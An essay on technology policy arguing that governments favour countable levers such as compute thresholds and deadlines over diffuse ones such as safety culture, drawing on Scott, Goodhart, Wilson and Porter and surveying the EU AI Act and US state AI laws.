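# Countable levers in technology policy and the AI risks they miss

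## Countable and diffuse levers: definitions and the argument

Governments have many ways to change how people develop and use a technology. Some are measured in numbers, such as a quota on computer chips or a research budget. Others work through people's knowledge, habits and expectations of each other, which have no agreed unit of measurement. European law on artificial intelligence (AI) contains an example of each. Under *Article 51* on the European Commission's AI Act website, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot, has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer then takes on extra duties for "systemic risk", roughly the risk of society-wide harm. It can meet those duties by signing a code of practice. Companies that sign the safety part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security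 Chapter*, commit among other things to promote "a healthy risk culture".

An official can check the number of operations using the company's records and some arithmetic. To check the risk culture, the official has to find out whether leaders explain the company's safety rules to staff, whether employees can challenge a decision, whether anyone acts on internal reports, and whether people who go to the authorities keep their jobs. The code lists all of these as indicators but sets no threshold for any of them.

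A *lever* is anything a government can act on to steer a technology. A *countable lever* has a numerical setting that an outsider can check. A *diffuse lever* works through many people's skills, habits or expectations and has no agreed unit of measurement. The claim is that governments favour countable levers for reasons that have little to do with how well those levers work, and that some AI risks are neglected as a result. This is plausible but hard to test, partly because several of the claim's terms have shifting meanings.

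### Legibility

The central idea comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who describes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) what officials do to a society so that they can govern it from a distance. He calls the result *legibility*. People, land or goods are legible when an outside authority can see and understand them in a standard form.

Scott opens with forestry in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Villagers used the forests for grazing, firewood, food, medicine and game, but the crown's officials mostly wanted to know how much saleable timber a forest would yield each year. In one early method, a line of assistants walked through the trees with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each size of tree, and drove a nail into every trunk they passed. They knew how many nails they had started with, so they could work out the number of trees of each size from the nails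 left over.

The foresters then planted new forests to suit their tables: Norway spruce, all of one age, in straight rows, with the undergrowth cleared away. The first crop did very well. Problems took most of a century to appear because the first spruces drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Later plantings grew less well, and Scott cites an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent.

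It is easy to take this as a story against measurement, and I think many readers do.

Foresters did the harm by remaking the forest to match what they had recorded with the nails, not by recording it, and even the remade forest was profitable for decades.

Local arrangements are also legible to the people who live with them. In a later essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott compared the names that villagers give to people and places with the names that states give them. The village names are precise enough for villagers, but the official ones serve a "stranger" who has to identify the same person or place across many localities. Legibility therefore depends on who is looking. Researchers in an AI laboratory may know whose warnings the managers ignore, while a regulator in Brussels does not.

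Being hard to observe from the capital does not make people free, either. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), gave the example of tenants of Flavius Apion, who was both a great landlord and the head of the Roman emperor Justinian's bureaucracy. Apion's hired men beat tenants who displeased them, and Justinian's limited view of the countryside did not help those tenants.

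### Four properties that people confuse

A thing is *legible* if an outsider can make sense of it in a standard form. An organisation chart that names the executive responsible for risk is legible, even though it contains no numbers. A thing is *countable* if it comes in amounts of an agreed unit. It is *verifiable by outsiders* if someone who distrusts the company can check the figure independently. A lever is *effective* if moving it changes the outcome the government cares about.

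Being countable, being verifiable by outsiders and improving safety often don't go together. The hours engineers spend on safety work can be counted, but outsiders can't easily check them because the employer keeps the timesheets. Anyone can verify the number of pages in a safety report, but requiring longer reports would not necessarily make a company safer. Letting a junior engineer halt a launch may make a company much safer, but outsiders could not quantify that.

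In *Governance Targets*, a textbook chapter, the French AI safety centre CeSIA argues that governments should act on targets that are measurable, controllable (there is a concrete way to influence them) and meaningful (they shape capabilities and risks). Training data does badly on these criteria even though it comes in obvious units. Officials can measure its quantity, but its quality and content are much harder to assess, and people can copy it without leaving a trace. CeSIA's "measurable" covers both counting and checking, but it helps to separate them, because a rule based on a count that nobody can check constrains only honest companies.

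A countable lever is, by definition, legible, countable and verifiable. The definition does not cover effectiveness, which needs separate evidence for each lever, whether countable or diffuse.

### Operations, chips and compute

Computing power is the standard example of a countable lever in AI because it can be measured in arithmetic operations. A model is essentially a long list of numbers, which training adjusts gradually to improve the model's outputs. Each adjustment requires multiplications and additions. One such operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and *training compute* is the total number of FLOPs a developer uses to train a model. According to an introductory passage of the AI Act, in the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the text, *CHAPTER V*, this total includes the long first stage of training, the generation of artificial training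 data, and the later fine-tuning that shapes particular behaviour.

A single chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 317 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand such chips working together would take about twelve days.

Those chips are *AI chips*, processors built to carry out huge numbers of simple operations at the same time. A developer can copy an algorithm or a dataset at almost no cost, but has to buy, house and power chips. Few companies can supply them. According to CeSIA, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. People in the field often use *compute* to mean the specialised chips plus the data centres and electricity that run them, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines it that way.

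Chips run models as well as train them. *Inference compute* is the number of operations that a trained model uses each time it runs, for instance to answer a question. Developers can get better answers by using more of it, letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as widespread. Developers can therefore substitute one kind of compute for the other. On the illustrative figures in *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute at inference. The training compute figure used in the law would then be a hundred times smaller for the same capability.

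### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A *proxy* is a quantity that a government measures in place of the thing it cares about. Training compute is a proxy for how capable a model is, and so perhaps for how dangerous it is. Two old observations describe how proxies fail.

The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the first in 1975. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, reviewed an approach to controlling money that the British authorities had adopted in 1971 and that gave them a good deal of trouble. Goodhart's law holds that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, explains that the pattern can be real and still depend heavily on the institutions in place when people collected the data. For example, if shoppers paid for nearly everything in cash, the amount of cash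 in circulation would track spending, but a government that rationed cash to curb spending would soon find shoppers paying by card.

Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more weight decision-makers put on a quantitative indicator, the more the people judged by it will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it tracks. In an experiment in Texarkana, schools paid teaching contractors according to each pupil's gain in test scores, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Milder versions are common. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026) describes academics who fit their research topics to what they think journals want, some of them just to survive, and managers who work on the indicators by which others judge their universities.

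*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts from a regulator who has a true goal *G* but can observe only a proxy *M*, and who accepts every case in which *M* reaches some threshold *c*. It distinguishes four ways *M* and *G* can diverge. The remedies differ, so it helps to know which mechanism is at work.

- In the *regressional* case, *M* equals *G* plus random noise. Picking cases with a high *M* also picks cases with a lot of noise, so *G* turns out lower than *M* suggested. No inexact measure escapes this.
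- In the *extremal* case, the relationship held in the range where people observed it and fails outside that range, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
- In the *causal* case, the regulator's own action breaks the link. A teacher who simply raises everyone's marks has not taught anybody anything.
- In the *adversarial* case, someone with other aims exploits the measure. The usual illustration, possibly a legend, is the reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

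A proxy can still be useful despite these problems. In the regressional case, the items that pass the threshold still have a higher *G* on average than the rest. A rough measure can be decent at identifying which models deserve a closer look but bad at finer distinctions. The adversarial case is the main worry for regulation, because companies know which proxy the rules use and can game it.

### Borderline cases

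A visa quota is a clear example of a countable lever, because the government issues the visas itself and knows the exact number. But if the aim is to bring in AI researchers, the country gains their *know-how*, the practical ability to design and build something, much of which people carry in their heads and never write down. The quota is then a countable lever used to obtain something diffuse. Anyone who argues that governments neglect skills because skills are hard to count has to account for the fact that a state can evidently act on a workforce through a number without being able to measure what the workforce knows.

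A rule that AI companies must spend a fixed share of their budget on safety also sets a clear number, but it is hard to decide which spending counts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes in safety research the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend, the study of what happens inside them, and testing and evaluation. A company would run many of those tests anyway to find out whether its product works. It could meet the target by relabelling existing work, so the rule is a countable lever only if outside auditors can check what companies classify as safety spending. The European code sets no fixed share. Its signatories commit to giving their risk staff people, money, information and computing resources that are "appropriate" for the risks, which is harder to game by reclassifying spending but also harder to enforce.

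Deadlines for reporting incidents are countable, but whether they achieve much depends on a diffuse lever, the willingness of staff to speak up. Under the European Commission's chapter, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure in which its model was involved, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm such as injury to health. Each period begins when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement, which depends on whether an engineer who notices something strange tells anybody.

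The last case is a published safety framework, a document in which a company sets out how it will assess and reduce the risks from its models. An outsider can confirm that it exists, read it and compare it with a rival's. It is legible and, as a document, verifiable, but no number measures it, and it isn't diffuse in the way a habit is. A good deal of regulation also falls between the two categories. If governments turn out to favor documents as much as numbers, then "countable" is too narrow a word for what attracts them, and Scott's "legible" is better.

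Safety culture can also be partly counted. One of the code's indicators is that staff report in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. A regulator could easily turn that into a required percentage, but Campbell's law suggests that managers would then try to raise the percentage whether or not staff became more comfortable.

### The argument in four premises

The claim about countable levers breaks down into four premises.

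1. Technology policy leans toward countable levers.
2. Political and bureaucratic incentives explain this lean better than the merits of the levers do.
3. Countable levers cover only some of the risks from AI.
4. The uncovered risks get less attention because of the lean, and would get more without it.

The complaint holds in full only if all four claims are true. If governments choose countable levers because those levers work best, neglecting other risks may be justified. If the neglected risks would get no more attention without counting, giving up the counts gains nothing.

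Whether a law leans toward countable levers depends largely on which part of its rules one examines. A rule's *trigger* decides who falls under it, and its *duty* is what they must then do. The EU AI Act's figure of 10²⁵ operations is a trigger, though the Commission can also designate a model by decision. Most of the duties that follow require judgement. A count of triggers could therefore show a strong lean in the same statute where a count of duties showed hardly any. The premise that governments favour countable levers would be in doubt if a broad survey of laws found that most binding duties require judgement, or if governments turned out to use diffuse levers about as often as those levers are available.

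The rival account is that governments choose counts because they are good tools. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capabilities and risks, regulators can quantify it and measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They also call it an imperfect proxy and would use it only as a first filter. A number that is easy to check both suits a cautious official and makes a rule enforceable, so the fact that governments choose such numbers does not establish their motive. Cases in which a count stopped tracking its goal would be better evidence. Merit looks like the better explanation if officials usually drop or repair such counts, and incentives do if officials keep them for years when better options are available. Even this evidence needs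 care, because slow legislation could cause the same delay.

A lever covers a risk, as the term is used here, if changing its setting makes the harm noticeably less likely or less severe. On the narrow reading, the premise is almost certainly true, since *Beyond Training* finds that every existing compute-threshold regime attaches duties to training compute and none to inference. CeSIA adds that specialised models in biology or cybersecurity might be dangerous with modest compute. The best reply is that nearly everything depends on compute. If the most dangerous models all need enormous computing resources, a government that controls those resources has some control over every risk those models pose, including risks nobody has named. Evidence that dangerous capabilities require large, observable amounts of compute would count heavily against the premise. The AI researcher Wei Dai draws a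 related distinction between safety problems that are legible to decision-makers and those that are not, though a legible problem can still have no countable lever.

The **neglect premise** is the hardest to establish, because it is about what would have happened otherwise. It requires *crowding out*, in which attention or money moves away from one lever because another is easier to measure. Some risks may instead be neglected because nobody knows what to do about them, or because no one with influence stands to lose from them. The premise fails if countries that rely less on counts pay no more attention to the neglected risks.

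Countable levers can also bring diffuse ones into effect. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Companies fall into that group, and so under the commitment on risk culture, mainly because of the number of operations used to train their models. Supporting the premise would require cases in which staff, money or legislative time moved from a diffuse lever to a countable one and a risk that only the diffuse lever could address got worse.

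## Why officials and legislators favour what can be counted

Economists and political scientists have suggested several reasons why people in government might choose a number over a judgement even when the number works less well. These include the rewards officials face, the way voters form opinions of politicians, and a weak agency's need to defend itself. Most of these writers were not thinking of AI or anything like it. Several of their accounts explain a preference for what is visible or written down better than they explain a preference for what can be counted.

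### Rewards for the measurable half of a job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model an employer whose worker has more than one task. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task and finds the work more burdensome as effort rises. The employer cannot see effort directly and has a noisy measure of it for only some tasks, so the employer can offer a fixed wage plus a bonus based on that measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking.

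A bonus for a measured task makes a worker do more of it, as the employer hopes. But if an unmeasured task competes for the worker's attention, time spent on it now costs the worker some of the bonus, so the worker spends less time on it.

Rewarding only measured effort can make a person's work less valuable, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the value of a teacher's work is the square root of measured effort times unmeasured effort, so that neither is worth much without the other. A teacher on a fixed salary puts 5 units into each, and the value is √(5 × 5) = 5. The school then introduces a bonus for test results, and the teacher responds with 11 units of measured effort and 1 of unmeasured effort. Total effort rises from 10 to 12, but the value falls to √(11 × 1), or about 3.3. A head teacher who looks only at the test results will think the bonus worked.

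Holmstrom and Milgrom work out the best bonus when there is one measured task (1) and one unmeasured task (2). In simplified notation it is:

bonus = (B₁ − k × B₂) ÷ (1 + risk term)

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task, and k is the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The risk term grows with the noise in the measure and with the worker's dislike of uncertain pay. If the tasks are equally valuable, k is 0.8 and the measure has no noise, the employer should offer only a fifth of the bonus it would offer if the measured task were the only one. If k is large enough, the best bonus is zero or negative.

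There are two ways around this problem. Sometimes doing one task makes the other easier, in which case k is negative and a reward for the measured task increases effort on both. An employer may also be able to give one person the measurable tasks and strong bonuses, and give the rest to a colleague on a flatter salary. A government could likewise try putting chip licences and the supervision of safety culture in separate offices with separate budgets, although Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that some tasks, such as producing a lot and producing it well, cannot always be separated.

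All this explains how a reward for counting does damage, but it is much less useful for explaining why anybody would offer the reward. The employer in the model understands the problem and often responds by paying a flat wage, even where a good measure of one task exists. The model is partly meant to explain why explicit bonuses are so rare. Homeowners, for example, seldom write incentives for finishing on time into their remodelling contracts, though commercial clients, who find it easier to specify and check quality, often do. Holmström also advised against over-strong incentives in his Nobel lecture in December 2016. Baskin's *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives* reports that his examples included Wells Fargo, an American bank whose staff invented fake accounts because the bank paid them for the number they opened.

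A legislature that reasoned like this employer would use numerical targets sparingly wherever it also wanted something it could not measure. The model supports premise 2 only if whoever rewards officials, most obviously voters, rewards counts without noticing or minding what they displace.

### What voters can see

Mani and Mukand (2007) study elections in which voters judge a government's competence by the results of its policies. They call a public good less visible if its results make competence harder to judge. In an earlier version, *Democracy and Visibility*, they show that governments shift resources towards the more visible goods, and that parties may compete over matters of little benefit to anyone. More democracy makes governments work harder, but it does not steadily improve the supply of every essential good. Unlike the employment model, this one gives voters an understandable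 reason to reward the wrong thing, since competence is easier to judge from visible results.

Visibility in this sense differs from countability, however. Voters can learn a good deal about a government from a collapsed bridge without any statistics, but hardly any voter could infer competence from the exact number of chips that exporters were refused permission to ship.

Two models of counterterrorism come closer to the choice between countable and diffuse levers. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) divides counterterrorism into measures against one particular tactic, which the public can observe, and general measures, which it cannot. Airport screening would be an example of the first and intelligence work of the second. Terrorists can switch from one mode of attack to another, so the division matters a great deal when the government's preferences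 differ from the voters'.

In *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability*, by contrast, the government, the voter and a minority community all want to prevent attacks. If the voter cares more about prevention, the government steps up the activities it directly controls, the community cooperates less, and security may get worse. The community's willingness to cooperate is a diffuse lever, and electoral pressure weakens it even though nobody intends that. These formal arguments show that such outcomes are possible among people who reason in the assumed way, but not how often they occur.

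Legislators have the additional problem of sharing responsibility with many colleagues. In *Congress*, a 1974 book on how American legislators seek re-election, the political scientist David Mayhew uses *credit claiming* to mean trying to make people believe that one is personally responsible for something the government did. Hardly anyone would believe a member who claimed to have curbed inflation, because there are 534 other members and voters cannot easily find out who did what. A dam in the district is much easier to claim credit for, and a member may get credit for one that he or she had nothing to do with. Mayhew calls such things *particularized benefits*. Each goes to a person, group or place small enough for one legislator to be recognisable as its source, and the legislator appears to have had a hand in the decision.

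In technology policy, Mayhew's account predicts that legislators will favour chip factories, university laboratories and the grants that pay for them. It predicts very little about compute thresholds or export limits, which deliver nothing to anybody's constituents. Members can still take public positions on those, but Mayhew argues that voters respond to the statement itself, so a speech in favour of responsible AI companies would serve a member as well as one in favour of a numerical limit. Mayhew also writes that it is "extraordinarily difficult to say" how particularized benefits affect elections. Legislators act on the lore that these benefits matter, which is enough to make them seek such benefits, but this affects spending much more than regulation.

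### Agencies that cannot show results

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), a book about the people who carry out policies, James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results. Natsios (2010) uses examples to explain this scheme in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development*.

| | Results are observable | Results are hard to observe |
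|---|---|---|
| **Work is observable** | Production agency: the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions | Procedural agency: the Occupational Safety and Health Administration |
| **Work is hard to observe** | Craft agency: the Army Corps of Engineers | Coping agency: police departments, schools, the State Department |

Wilson warned that managers of production agencies may give most of their attention to the outcomes that are easiest to measure. That is close to premise 2, but most offices that deal with AI are not production agencies. An office that licenses chip exports can watch its own staff at work but will seldom learn whether refusing a licence slowed a rival's progress. An office that supervises safety culture may see neither what its inspectors notice inside a company nor whether the company became safer.

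Wilson expected agencies like these to worry more about complaints about their conduct than about countable results. *Wilson on Bureaucracy Belated Review* (2013) quotes his observation that police administrators "rarely lose their jobs because the crime rate has gone up", but they can easily lose them if someone shows that officers beat a prisoner or ignored a call. School administrators survive falling reading scores but get into trouble over controversial textbooks. Crime rates and reading scores are about as countable as anything in government, yet careers did not depend on them. The reviewer reads Wilson as saying that people fall back on judging an agency by its procedures when its goals are vague or in conflict.

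Wilson's observation predicts checklists, records and sign-offs, which need not contain numbers. It fits the published safety framework better than the compute threshold, and it suggests that officials favour what is easy to check, whether or not it can be counted. The observation also reflects its time. From 2002, American federal law attached sanctions to school test scores, which shows that a determined legislature can make a count matter in an agency of this kind.

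### The case of foreign aid

Andrew Natsios, a former student of Wilson's who headed the American aid agency USAID in the early 2000s, argues that the same thing happened there. Reformers from the 1990s onwards tried to run USAID like a production agency, although much of its work was of the coping kind. Some of the agency's work was delivering goods and services, such as vaccines and food. The rest was building institutions and persuading governments to change their policies, which took years and depended on the cooperation of people abroad.

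The pressure came from the auditors, budget offices and congressional committees that monitor other agencies, which Natsios calls the counter-bureaucracy. They penalised USAID for missing paperwork, but not when its staff seldom talked to local officials about reform. Natsios, who had also run the agency's disaster relief, noticed that a feared inspector general went after long-term development projects but left disaster relief alone. He later attributed this to relief's popularity and its quick, measurable results.

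Foreign aid spending shifted towards programmes whose results were easier to count. Health programmes grew from about 6 per cent of the foreign aid budget in the 1995 fiscal year to nearly 30 per cent in 2008. In 2009 the rule of law and good governance received 8 per cent, or 4 per cent excluding Afghanistan and Iraq. Scholarships for officials and others from poor countries, which USAID staff considered their most successful programme, fell from 17,000 or 18,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 1,000 a year.

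These figures show a shift but do not establish that measurement caused it, and Natsios briefly mentions other causes. No interest group opposes saving children's lives, whereas farm lobbies oppose agricultural aid and powerful people abroad feel threatened by the rule of law. The United States also launched a very large AIDS programme during these years, and the epidemic was reason enough to do so.

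The essay presents it as a central principle of development theory that the programmes easiest to measure are the least transformational and the hardest to measure are the most, but Natsios offers thin support for this. Most of it is anecdotal, such as the conventions that wrote Afghanistan's constitution and the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto's research on property rights for the poor. The main statistical evidence is a study of twenty years of USAID spending on democracy and governance, which found a positive effect on democracy, some of it delayed by several years. The study is evidence that one hard-to-measure kind of programme worked, but it does not compare programmes by how measurable they are. The researchers also used two numerical indices of democracy to establish the effect, so even this programme's results could eventually be counted.

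Health care in Afghanistan poses a similar problem for the claim. USAID and other donors built a network of clinics, and the agency's health staff predicted that results would take at least six or seven years. By 2008 mortality among children under five had fallen by 26 per cent. This was slow institution-building with measurable results, so impatience might explain much of what Natsios blames on counting.

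In Devpolicy's *USAID* (2010), Cate Rogers is sympathetic to the essay but contrasts it with the economist William Easterly's view that aid cannot bring about development and should pay for particular tasks that people clearly want done. If Easterly is right, aid agencies should buy vaccines and bed nets, and the programmes most worth funding are also ones whose results can be measured. Rogers also agreed with a reader that the essay passes over USAID's own failures to set targets and measure results, which helped to bring in the overseers. Dan Honig's research, summarised in Scholars Strategy Network's *How Frequent Reporting of Quantitative Accountability Measures Can Undermine Bureaucratic Performance*, provides stronger evidence than the essay that the push to meet targets sometimes makes agencies perform worse. Even a World Bank handbook on measuring public administration warns that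 any measure will create incentives to neglect something.

### Numbers as protection

Another explanation is that officials count to defend themselves against critics. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Theodore Porter (1996) argues that insistence on impersonal rules comes from distrust. A group can rely on its own judgement if others accept it, but when rivals and critics can challenge the group, it adopts methods that leave, or appear to leave, no room for judgement.

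Porter's main example is cost-benefit analysis, which began with the Army Corps of Engineers and which economists took up only later. The Corps built dams and waterways, and members of Congress wanted these for their districts, so the committees did not look closely at its calculations. A 1936 law then required the expected benefits of any flood-control project to exceed its costs, and the budgets grew very large. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose from public dams and canals, sent representatives to the hearings to attack the Corps's freight forecasts and its assumptions about interest rates.

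The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice was supposed to depend on whether irrigation or flood control would bring the greater benefit, but the agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory answers. President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, Congress backed the Corps, and the fight lasted more than a decade. To avoid another like it, the government moved to uniform methods, supervised by its budget office and later by the courts, and agencies brought in academic economists to apply them.

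*In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review of Porter's book on the subject for *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how accountants and actuaries in Victorian Britain avoided standard accounting rules for insurance firms, despite some serious scandals, by asking the government to rely on their skill and on private understandings. Ravetz thinks this closed, informal style of regulation persisted, and blames it in part for the mad cow disease epidemic, when a complacent government failed even to set up a database of affected cattle and herds.

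If Porter is right, counts should be most common where an agency is new, contested and open to challenge, as most of the bodies that now regulate AI are. The history is persuasive about the Corps, but a few cases cannot show how general the pattern is. Budgets grew along with the controversy in the 1930s, and large budgets are a good reason to compare projects carefully whether or not an agency is under attack.

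Powerful people also use numbers. Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company, ran the Defense Department in the 1960s with a planning system from the RAND Corporation, and his staff tracked the Vietnam War by the ratio of enemy deaths. Colin Powell, who served in Vietnam as a young officer, later wrote of "precise indices to measure the immeasurable", as Natsios recounts. McNamara hardly needed numbers to cover for a weak position. His subordinates had to do the counting, much as American regulators between the wars pressed accountants to use standard figures when the accountants would have preferred to give opinions. Weakness may better explain who has to submit to a count than who asks for one.

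### The case for countable rules on their merits

The distrust Porter describes may also be deserved. Before the Corps had to defend its calculations, legislators handed out dams as patronage. If officials adopt a number to protect themselves and it also stops them from doing favours, their motive does the public no harm.

Porter's discussion of income tax illustrates the general case. If the law merely asked everyone to contribute a fair share, people would plead hardship or point to their good works. If experts instead decided what each person owed, they might well do a better job than the tax rules do, but similar people in different places would pay different amounts, and taxpayers would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power.

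This argument applies at least as strongly to AI companies. An official who dislikes a company's owner or its politics can always find fault with its risk culture, but would find it much harder to claim that the company performed 10²⁵ operations when it performed a tenth of that. The number also protects the public from favouritism, because an official who wants to spare a friend has to explain away a figure that others can check.

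Companies can also plan around a number. Before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model, a developer can estimate how many operations the training will take and find out which duties will apply. It cannot calculate whether a regulator will think its staff feel free enough to raise concerns. If the two go to court, a judge can settle a dispute about operations from chip records and arithmetic, but a dispute about the company's culture requires the judge to choose between rival experts or defer to the regulator. A regulator that expects to lose such cases may not bring them.

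In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards as a question of cost. The content of a *rule*, such as a speed limit, is set before people act. With a *standard*, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, a court decides the content afterwards, when it applies the standard. Rules cost more to write because someone has to work out in advance what the law requires. Standards cost more to use because everyone who follows one must work this out for themselves, and the court must do it again. Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 each time. The rule costs $9 million more at the start but saves $90,000 per case, so it becomes cheaper after 100 cases.

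On these invented figures, a rule suits thousands of chip shipments, and a standard suits the handful of companies that train the most advanced models. A sensible legislature might then use a number to determine which developers are covered, since every developer has to check, and leave the duties of those few companies to judgement, roughly as the EU's AI Act does. On this reading, good drafting seems enough to explain the mixture, without any bureaucratic bias.

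Kaplow's analysis, however, applies to rules in general, not only numerical ones. The article separates when a law gets its content from how simple or complex the law is, and a ban on exports to a list of named companies is a rule with no threshold. Rules also catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct, and this gets worse if the technology changes after officials write the rule. The many revisions and reversals of American limits on computing exports since the 1990s are one way to check whether officials correct a number when that happens.

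Legal certainty explains fewer cases than premise 2 does. It matters when a rule binds outsiders who can go to court, but not when a ministry divides its budget or promotes its staff. It therefore can't explain USAID's performance indicators, the kill ratios in Vietnam or the practice of paying researchers by the number of papers they publish, none of which protected anyone's legal rights. Incentives seem to explain counts in spending and management better. For compute thresholds and other binding limits, the explanation that officials choose counts on their merits is at least as good as the one from incentives.

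### Why lobbying does not prevent countable limits

Such limits are rather surprising under a common theory of interest groups, which holds that small groups with a lot at stake usually organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose that relaxing an export limit would earn one chip designer another $2 billion, and that the added risk costs each of 300 million citizens the equivalent of $10. The citizens lose $3 billion between them, but few will write to their representative over $10, while the designer will hire lobbyists.

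When a limit is a number, the lobbyists also know exactly what to ask for. The company can work out how much each change in the limit is worth and check afterwards whether it got what it wanted. A duty to maintain a healthy risk culture gives lobbyists no such target. Taken alone, this theory therefore predicts few countable limits on a concentrated industry but many countable favours. Mayhew notes that before 1934, tariffs for local industries were among the main things that members of Congress had to offer.

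Companies may prefer a numerical limit if the alternative is an official who can block a product on vague grounds, and they may then lobby only over where the limit is set. The dispute over dams ended in a somewhat similar way. According to Porter, the electricity companies and railways won few of their battles with the Corps, but their questions made it very hard for the agency to defend its discretion, so it had to spell out its calculations in more detail.

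A numerical limit can also help people who want strict rules, because it makes concessions harder to hide. If a government raises a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, any journalist can report that it is now ten times as high. If a regulator quietly relaxes its view of what counts as "appropriate" staffing for a risk team, outsiders may never find out. But a numerical limit also makes lobbying easier to target, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

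If companies accept numerical limits because they can bargain over them, the limits should start out lenient and loosen when lobbying is intense. If instead limits last because loosening them is embarrassing, they should stay in place long after the industry has asked for looser ones. Chips get faster every year, though, so an official who raises a limit may only be adjusting it to cover the same class of machine.

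## How much of AI law and policy rests on counts

The simplest test of premise 1, that technology policy leans toward countable levers, is to read the rules and see what their numbers are used for. As of December 2026, the main American measures on the most advanced AI are three state laws, a voluntary agreement between the White House and six companies, and an executive order. Members of Congress have also made three large proposals. The laws that bind companies contain many numbers, which mainly determine which companies are covered.

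### Three state laws with the same two numbers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", defined as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts later fine-tuning toward that total and also covers developers who intend to use that much computing power. Covered developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have most of the duties.

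Most of the duties involve writing things down. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, such as how it decides that a model could be dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who work on these risks against retaliation if they report a serious danger.

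Nearly every number in these duties is a length of time. The main exception is the definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Because that harm has not happened, the developer has to forecast whether its model would "materially contribute" to it, and outsiders cannot check the forecast by counting anything.

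A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish a new model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not a summary of its risk assessments. It still has to report incidents and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without publishing a safety framework. Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to handle the paperwork, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that this may require another law.

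New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 identified developers by the cost of their computing, but lawmakers had already agreed to use revenue instead, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same two thresholds as California's SB 53 and much of the same wording. It lacks whistleblower protections, the part of SB 53 that most affects whether employees speak up.

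New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The period can begin when a company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so the company cannot gain time by delaying its decision.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It also uses thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million and a 72-hour deadline, but it adds an annual audit, starting in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor must judge whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law and assess its internal controls, including whether it has empowered the senior staff responsible for them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next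 phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

### Federal agreements and proposals

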